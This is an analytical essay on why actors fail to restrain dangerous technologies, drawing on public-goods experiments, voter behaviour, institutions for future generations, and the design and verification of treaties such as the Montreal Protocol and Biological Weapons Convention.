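Restraint is usually a weakest-effort good, meaning that the outcome depends on whoever does the least. If 19 countries refrain from releasing a dangerous organism and the twentieth releases it, the restraint of the other 19 achieves little. Adding more actors therefore makes failure more likely.

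When developing a protective technology is a best-effort good, everyone benefits if at least one team succeeds, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance of that. If five teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of developing a broad vaccine, the chance is 67 percent. With 20 teams, it is 99 percent. Here, shared errors lower the chance of success, because 20 teams pursuing the same flawed design are little more likely to succeed than one. A funder should therefore support different approaches.

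Actors are more tempted to leave the work to others when the best effort counts than when the weakest does, because an actor who makes the weakest effort reduces its own benefit as well as everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) found the most free riding for best-effort goods and the least for weakest-effort goods. This suggests that people who agree a step is dangerous have an incentive to hold back, but that incentive doesn't restrain someone who thinks the step is safe or expects to profit from it.

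### Gene-edited children

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV. Three years earlier, as UN News (2015) reported, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had opposed heritable genetic changes. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans, and at least one tried to talk him out of them, so he had good evidence that others disagreed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

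He apparently believed he was doing good, as the model assumes, but he also stood to become famous. The case only partly fits the weakest-effort pattern, because one scientist was enough to break the norm but the direct harm was limited to the edited children and any descendants they have. Restraint by every other laboratory was still worthwhile, since each further birth would have put another child at risk.

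### Reflecting sunlight

Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1 degree.

Private releases of sulphur dioxide have so far been far too small to affect the climate. In 2022, the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying a few grams of the gas from Mexico without seeking government approval. The company then sold "cooling credits" to pay for more. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Releasing that much gas would take more than a trillion of the original balloons.

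One small company that ignores the norm barely changes the climate, because the effect depends on how much all the companies release together, but a large country could change it alone. Countries could also disagree in good faith about whether to try, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that such methods could cool the planet relatively quickly but might have many unintended consequences. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, so a country that stopped early could reverse a mistake. If it stopped suddenly after decades, the warming that the particles had offset would return quickly.

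### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody can build one yet, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away. They called on scientists not to create such organisms, fearing that immune systems would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators would not limit their numbers. In the worst case, the bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants.

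Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the danger was serious. They changed their minds after examining it together, which is what Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is meant to achieve. In 2025, two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 other researchers, funders and policymakers had joined the call for restraint.

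The danger is still uncertain, and scientists could settle some of the questions only by creating mirror bacteria. But holding back would mean giving up unusually little. Adamala and colleagues want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these molecules could be used in longer-lasting drugs and chemists can produce them without the bacteria. If the critics are wrong about the danger, the world loses a scientific achievement and perhaps a convenient way to manufacture some molecules.

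In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* recommended international safeguards well before anyone can create such an organism. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating one. Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, and stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but no binding worldwide ban exists, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by co-hosts of a September meeting in Singapore.

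Voluntary restraint may become less reliable as the technology improves. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's warning that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more actors might attempt it. Suppose each capable actor independently has a 0.1 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 1 percent with ten actors and about 63 percent with 1,000. Adamala and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some of the components a builder would need, so that any attempt remains difficult, slow and expensive.

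Scientists disagree about how early these restrictions should begin. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some would prohibit mirror ribosomes, the reversed form of the structures that build proteins in cells. An early limit could hold back useful drug research, but a late one would let more laboratories get within a few steps of a complete mirror organism.

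## Why present decision-makers underprovide for the future

A pathogen detection network could go unbuilt even if there were no rival states or reckless laboratories. Today's taxpayers would pay for it, but many of the people it would protect in 2055 have not been born. Suppose it costs each present taxpayer 150, and is worth 50 to them and 400 to someone living in thirty years. If the two could meet, the later person could pay the taxpayer 200 to fund it, and both would gain. Since they can't, a taxpayer who counts only their own benefit will refuse to pay.

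Later people also can't vote against the government that refused, sue it, or withhold their cooperation. Fear of retaliation helps people living at the same time cooperate, but nobody alive now has to fear retaliation from people in 2055.

Governments can pass some of the cost to later taxpayers by borrowing. But those taxpayers have no say in what the money buys, and a government can just as easily borrow for tax cuts or pensions. Whether it builds the network therefore depends largely on how much people today care about those who come after them. Several experiments have measured what people will give up for others who can't repay them.

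### A resource that one group can use up

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put online participants into groups of five, called generations. The first generation received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

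Most participants (68 percent) took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Even so, of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only 4 survived the first. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth.

A small minority can do this much damage because one person can exhaust the pool. If four members take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60. If 68 percent of people cooperate, the chance that all five members of a random group do is 0.68^5, or about 15 percent.

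Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Every member proposed an amount, and everyone received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Under this rule, three cooperators are enough to protect the pool. At the original rate of cooperation, a group would have at least three about 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 percent, which raises that probability to nearly 99 percent. The researchers' explanation is that many people are willing to hold back only if others do too, and a binding vote guarantees that.

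Most of the benefit of voting disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five members and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations using the participants' decisions, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three members.

Voting conserves a shared pool for later generations only if most voters already care about those generations and the sacrifice is not too large. Selfish people would vote to take everything. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the amount a generation could safely take, each reduction of 10 units cut a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

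A personal stake in the future can also help. In a similar game, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021, *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*) gave some participants a 50 percent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These participants generally cooperated more, although the effect disappeared when they heard recordings of people chatting, perhaps because the noise made the group seem larger. A voter deciding on protections for 2055 may have a similar stake at thirty but probably not at eighty.

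### Paying now to avoid a later loss

In Hauser's game, restraint never benefits the people who show it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied an easier case, in which the players risk losing their own money if the group fails. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they faced a fixed chance of losing it all.

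A fair share was €20. The table compares what a player keeps after paying that share in a successful group with what the player could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept if all pay their share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the players were better off on average without the protection, so they were reasonable not to buy it. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half the groups failed, mostly by a small margin, even though every player stood to gain from success. This is an assurance game, in which a player who expects the others to fall short has no reason to pay.

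Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, changed when the reward arrived and who received it. Groups of six again had to raise €120, this time to earn an extra €45 per member. Some groups would receive the money the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, whose climate benefits would come over several decades and go to many other people.

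Every group in the tree-planting version failed. The seven-week delay reduced cooperation much less. *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013), a university press release on the experiment, reports that many participants contributed to the trees at first, so they were not simply indifferent.

In the tree-planting version, the benefit came much later and also went to other people. A selfish player would pay €20 to receive €45 in seven weeks but would pay nothing for the trees, however soon they grew. The experiment therefore can't separate impatience from selfishness, but both usually apply when a government decides whether to protect people in 2055.

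People's willingness to pay for later generations may also be easier to change than these results suggest. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that participants discounted benefits to later generations less after being prompted to think about their legacy. It is unclear how long such an effect would last outside the laboratory.

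### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how cooperation changes when people don't know how much is needed to prevent a disaster. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than a danger threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

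With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, each member's fair share is 15, which costs €6. If the other nine members buy theirs, the tenth decides whether the disaster happens. Buying nothing would save that player €6 but cost them €15 from the disaster and €0.75 from the missing chips, so even a selfish player should buy. But if the others buy nothing, one person can't reach 150 alone and should also buy nothing. As in other assurance games, both outcomes are stable, but communication can help everyone reach the better one.

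Uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the ordinary €0.05 added, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer, less than its €1 price. It is worth €2 to the group, so the members would do best to buy all 200 chips together, but each has a reason to leave the purchase to the others.

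| What the students knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average pledged by group | Average bought by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Students who knew the threshold nearly always kept their pledges. Two groups failed, each because one member bought far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students pledged more, but most bought less than they had promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, because each member could still see that their share was needed to prevent the loss.

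The amount of uncertainty also matters. With these payoffs, buying a €1 chip is in a person's own interest only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, confirmed that behaviour changes sharply around such a dividing line. Research that narrows the range can therefore fail to improve cooperation for years and then improve it greatly. Even a very uncertain threshold seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that people contribute more when they know that a danger point exists somewhere than when they expect only gradual harm.

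Binding votes might also overcome this problem. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the shared-pool game with 415 online workers. Some knew that a generation could safely take 40 units, while others knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. When the limit was known, 17 percent of generations preserved the pool without voting and 88 percent did with it. When the limit was ambiguous, the figures were 23 and 85 percent.

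The true limit was 40 in both versions, so a group that ignored the uncertainty and aimed for the middle of the range was always safe, whereas cautious voters would have taken only 30. The result shows that voting can keep people cooperating when they are unsure of the limit, but not that they will leave enough margin for error.

### How far the games carry over

Balmford's participants could earn a bonus of at most $1, far less than the sums in a national research budget. Low stakes probably don't explain the results by themselves. Lohse and Waichman ran a laboratory version with €10 per person (*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*), which Balmford and colleagues cite as another case in which few groups preserved the resource. But neither experiment can reproduce the pressure on a minister who would have to close a hospital to pay for the detection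 network.

Other features of the games may make people look less cooperative than they are. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet notes that her players could not punish one another or build a reputation, and would probably have cooperated more if they had been able to do so. Governments and companies do have reputations to protect, but only among people alive at the time.

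The games also leave out much of what makes technology policy difficult. Barrett and Dannenberg's students all knew that missing the threshold would cost each of them between €10 and €20, whereas scientists deciding whether to restrict a line of research may disagree about whether there is any danger. But the scientists can learn more and revise their plans, while the students had to buy their chips before a spinning wheel determined the threshold.

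Many technological risks have no threshold for people to coordinate around. Each additional laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen raises the chance of a leak a little, so no laboratory is clearly the one that makes the work too dangerous. This resembles the uncertain version of the chip game, because each participant's restraint only slightly lowers the chance of disaster. A rule that requires three of five suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA resembles the partial vote, because a customer with bad intentions can go to the other two.

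The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying what helps or hinders cooperation than for predicting how often it will succeed. The survival rate of 4 in 18 pools is not an estimate of how likely a real screening law is to last.

### What voters reward

Elections provide evidence with much higher stakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared changes in federal disaster spending in US counties with changes in each county's vote over five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, after allowing for national swings. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but they found no gain from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning.

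From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. These are average returns on a small budget, and they would presumably fall if the government spent much more. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15, and even $4 would be a very good return.

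Many of the voters who failed to reward preparedness would have benefited from it themselves within four years, so these losses didn't fall only on later generations. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters didn't reward it. Relief often comes as a payment to a particular household, while a flood barrier protects everyone behind it. Relief is also easier to see, and a barrier's benefits may appear only after the president who paid for it has left office.

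Newer research suggests that voters do care about prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent would put relief first. Support remained higher for prevention after respondents had considered arguments for both. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent more on prevention, and real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

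Both findings can be true, because survey respondents learn what a candidate has spent on prevention, while voters in an ordinary election may never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, governments could improve matters by publicising preparedness work, without changing what voters want. However, the surveys did not use random samples of the population, and someone can favour prevention in general but object to a particular levee or tax.

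The surveys also provide little evidence of how much respondents value protections whose benefits would arrive after their deaths. People who want a flood barrier for their own town may not feel as strongly about a refuge for survivors in 2150.

### Plans that fail when the bill arrives

Even a government that cares about the long run may not carry out its own plans. A plan is time inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

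Suppose a detection network would cost 60 to build next year and bring a benefit of 100 a decade later. A government gives full weight to the current year and half weight to everything later. Today, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20, and the government announces it. A year later, the cost counts in full and the plan is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10. Starting next year instead would again seem worth 20, so the government postpones the network, and it can keep postponing it indefinitely while sincerely intending to build it.

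This reversal comes from the special weight ministers put on the present, perhaps because the next election is close. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't cause it. At 2 percent a year, the network would be worth about 22 when the bill arrived and slightly less a year earlier. A government with a high constant rate might reject the network, but it would do so from the beginning.

A plan can also fail because people anticipate what the government will do. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once thousands of families have moved in, protecting them is the better choice. People who expect this build on the plain anyway. Generous disaster relief can have the same effect, since people who expect compensation have less reason to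 avoid the danger.

Changes of government add to the problem. A party that supports a thirty-year programme may hold office for only eight of those years, and its successor can cancel the programme just before it starts to produce benefits. Knowing this, the first party may prefer projects that it can finish and take credit for.

### Giving later generations a representative

One possible remedy is to have someone represent future generations. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes a laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of each three-person group played this role. These groups made more sustainable choices. But a representative in a group of three has a third of the votes, and real representatives of future generations usually have much less power.

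In 2007, Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could investigate complaints about environmental threats. From 2012, a reform abolished the separate office and gave its work to a less independent deputy in the general ombudsman's office. Israel's parliament had created a similar commissioner in 2001 but did not appoint a successor when the first term ended in 2006. Both offices were meant to correct governments' short-term outlook, but they depended on later politicians for their survival.

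Wales has gone further. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner and also requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which the bodies must answer but can reject. Supporters of the Act often mention the Welsh government's decision in 2019 to cancel a motorway near Newport, which the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister also cited the cost, so it is hard to know how much difference the Act made. In 2025, the Auditor General for Wales found some good examples of the Act in use but concluded that it was not producing the intended change across the public sector.

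Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. It studies long-term issues such as new technologies and responds to the government's reports on the future. Its members sit in the parliament that could abolish it, which may help it last. But it does not normally handle legislation, so it can warn of a danger without being able to make a ministry spend money on addressing it.

None of these countries offers a clean test, because governments that create such institutions probably care more about the long run to begin with, and nobody can observe what Wales would have done without its commissioner. Balmford and colleagues also mention a 2016 experiment by Milinski and others in which groups that acted through elected representatives cooperated less. Most government decisions pass through representatives, so the success of direct voting in the shared-pool game may not carry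 over to them.

### Agencies and earmarked money

Governments can also hand decisions to an agency that ministers can't easily overrule. The usual model is an independent central bank. A government may promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, so it gives control of interest rates to officials who don't face voters. Rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the decades before 1990, although countries whose citizens strongly disliked inflation may have been more willing to make their banks independent.

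A technology safety agency would be harder to hold to account than a central bank. Anyone can check inflation against the bank's target every month, but a safety agency might go twenty years without a disaster through skill or luck, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. It could become lax without anyone noticing, or so cautious that it blocked useful work. Its independence would make it harder for voters to correct either mistake.

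Earmarking money can also protect a long programme from annual budget disputes. In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required nuclear power companies to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards the permanent disposal of their waste. People who used the electricity would therefore pay to protect later generations. The government promised to start taking the waste in 1998.

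The federal government missed that date. In 2010, after years of opposition from Nevada, it moved to abandon the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. A court later ruled that the government could not keep charging for a service it had no plan to provide, and the fee stopped in 2014. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository for the waste. The earmarked fee made one generation pay, but Congress still had to release the money each year, and a later government had to impose the repository on a state that didn't want it.

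## Which agreements to restrain a technology hold

A government can make its own ministries plan for the long run, but it can't make another government do so, so it needs an agreement to deal with a danger that crosses borders. Such an agreement can fail if countries refuse to join, if members cheat without anyone noticing, or if they cheat openly and face no consequences.

### Why countries stay out

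There is no world government to force a country to join a treaty or keep to it. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties have to be self-enforcing. Each member must be better off staying than leaving, and any punishment must be one the other members would want to carry out.

Suppose ten identical countries could each give up a polluting technology. Doing so costs a country 100 and benefits each of the ten, including itself, by 40. No country will do it alone, since it would pay 100 to gain 40. If all ten did it, each would be 300 better off.

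Suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and act in their joint interest. With two members, each would get 80 from their combined restraint, which is less than the cost of 100. With three, each would get 120, for a net gain of 20. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves and the country that left would gain nothing. But a fourth country won't join, because it already gets 120 without restraining itself and would net only 60 as a member.

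The table repeats the calculation for smaller benefits.

| Benefit to each country when one restrains | Countries that join | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 22 | 5 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 11 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

All ten countries join only when there is almost nothing to gain. The three-member treaty does more good but still falls 2,100 short of the possible gain. With 100 countries and a benefit of 40, the treaty would still have three members and achieve only 3 percent of the possible gain. In both models in Barrett (1994), self-enforcing agreements likewise achieve little when many countries share a resource.

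The ten countries might try to do better by threatening to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves. Each would then choose between 300 and nothing. But if one left anyway, the other nine would still gain 260 each by carrying on, so they would probably drop the threat, and the leaver would get 360. Barrett makes the same objection to a well-known result in game theory, that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any outcome. The result assumes that the players never renegotiate, but members of real treaties often do.

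Economists disagree about how general the pessimistic result is. In *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) argue that it comes from particular formulas for costs and benefits, and identify conditions under which many countries join even when the potential gains are large. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, letting countries form two treaties instead of one doesn't help much, at least when there are many countries.

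### Making it costly to stay out

Members can also restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 10. In the first example, staying out saves a country 60, because it avoids a cost of 100 but loses the 40 that its own restraint would bring it. With three members, the restrictions cost an outsider 30, so it stays out. With seven, they cost it 70, so it joins, and so does every other outsider. A treaty with ten members is stable, because any country that left would face restrictions from the other nine.

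The difficulty is getting from three members to seven. A minimum-participation clause helps by delaying the treaty until enough countries have ratified it. If the minimum is seven, a country can ratify early without risk because it has no obligations until six others ratify. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined such a clause with a ban on trading those chemicals with non-members. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

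Trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so outsiders may doubt a threat to use them. Barrett thinks the threat was credible in the ozone case because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Blocking imports from those countries protected the members' own companies. The same threat is harder to use for climate change, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and Barrett considered it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded product. The European Union has since begun charging for the emissions behind a short list of imports, including steel and cement.

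Barrett also argues that a penalty strong enough to keep countries in a treaty will stop them from cheating, because the most a country can gain by cheating is what it would get as an outsider. When Russia threatened to miss its obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the other members' hint of trade restrictions was enough to deter it. Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign, but this may only show that they avoid signing demanding ones.

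### Inspections that reveal too much

Countries negotiating over weapons also face the risk that a rival will cheat in secret. Inspections could expose cheating, but countries seldom agree to them, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage worth more to it than the agreement.

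These requirements can conflict. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a country would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. Its rival then needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating. For every 10 percentage points that inspections add to the chance of detection, they also reveal military secrets worth 5 to the rival, which values the agreement at 20.

| Detection by spies and satellites alone | Detection that inspections must add | Value of the secrets revealed | Outcome |
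|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0 | Agreement without inspections |
| 30% | 30 points | 15 | Agreement with inspections |
| 10% | 50 points | 25 | No agreement |

Inspections can reveal secrets so valuable that a rival would do better to use them and abandon the agreement. The other country foresees this and refuses the inspections. If inspections revealed nothing of value beyond whether each country was complying, the two could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

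Coe and Vaynman find examples of all three outcomes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size and number of their large warships. They needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They couldn't agree on limits for armies and air forces. Civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft, so France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

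In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The agreement depended on redesigning the inspections. The United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

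Iraq is an example of a failure to reach an agreement. In the 1990s, the agency that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out hidden weapons would also have learned how to reach him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this danger. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of inspections as evidence that they continued. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

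Better surveillance doesn't necessarily make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help a country check compliance but also help it gather military intelligence.

### Telling weapons from civilian products

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

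| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Countries rely on spying or tightly limited inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Countries can accept thorough inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Agreements nearly always fail. |

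Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so outsiders have to look inside to tell which it is doing. But a nuclear plant is usually separate from a country's other industry and its armed forces, so inspectors learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Satellites moved from the most favourable category to the least favourable. In the early 1960s, they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers had agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive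 ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections would reveal too much.

It can be hard to tell whether an agreement was reached because of the technology itself or because surveillance improved. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze their missile forces in the 1960s but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellite photography. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the Soviet Union had begun putting military missiles in underground silos, so the missiles no longer looked like civilian space rockets. Both changes probably helped.

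The classification involves a lot of judgement, and the most favourable category has only two cases. The only agreement in the least favourable category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because it can't be verified. Their theory is therefore better at explaining which agreements countries can verify than which ones they will sign.

### Whether treaties change what countries do

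In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how well treaties work. One of the researchers says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that the team searched about 24,000 records for statistical evaluations of treaties. They found 224 studies and could combine the results of about 82, covering 53 treaties in all.

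To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers converted each study's result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic partly reflects how certain an effect is, not only how large, so a small effect can score higher than a large one if its study was bigger.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five areas, the only design feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Larger negotiating groups tended to produce weaker treaties,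 perhaps because more countries had to approve every clause.

The researchers' published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the comparisons they would make, so they didn't find the result on enforcement by trying comparisons until one worked. It is still only a correlation. Countries may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The average also combines very different treaties. A government that mistreats its own citizens does little direct harm to other members, so they have little reason to punish it, whereas a country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets.

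The finding on transparency is an average over treaties that often had no penalties, so it doesn't show that inspections are pointless. Knowing that a rival has cheated doesn't help if nobody responds. In an assurance game, though, discovery alone can be enough to make an agreement hold.

### Eight attempts at restraint

The table compares eight attempts to restrain a technology, only some of which are treaties. The pause on recombinant DNA was a voluntary agreement among scientists, human cloning is mainly subject to national laws, and the encryption controls were an American policy.

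| Attempt | Who stayed out | Whether others could check | What violators faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Almost nobody | Yes, from trade records and air samples | Trade restrictions | Held |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | The United States, and developing countries had no limits | Yes, mainly from fuel statistics | A penalty they could escape by leaving | Too narrow to stop global emissions rising |
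| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | India, Israel and Pakistan, and later North Korea | Mostly, through inspections | Sanctions, political pressure and sometimes force | Mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Few countries | No | Very little | Broken in secret |
| Pause on recombinant DNA (1974–75) | Apparently nobody | Partly, by colleagues and funders | Damage to their careers | Held for its few months |
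| Ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Dozens of countries | Mainly after use | No fixed penalty | Held so far |
| Human cloning (since 1997) | Countries without a ban | Only partly | National criminal law | Held so far |
| US encryption export controls (1990s) | Other countries | No | Prosecution in the United States | Failed |

The Montreal Protocol did well on all three points. Its members have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Air samples also revealed a violation without anyone having to enter a factory. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery.

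The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, failed mainly because countries could decline to join or could leave. The United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could avoid this by withdrawing. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. The countries that stayed met their targets, in some cases by buying credits from others. Barrett had warned in 1999 that the negotiators were concentrating on targets when they should first have asked what they could enforce.

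The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it hidden inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the leak in 1992. Other countries later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

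American controls on encryption failed because there was almost nothing to inspect. People could copy a program over the internet, and the source code of one well-known program left the country legally as a printed book. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but in 2015 many websites and browsers still supported the deliberately weak encryption designed for export, and researchers showed that attackers could force them to use it.

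### When bans work

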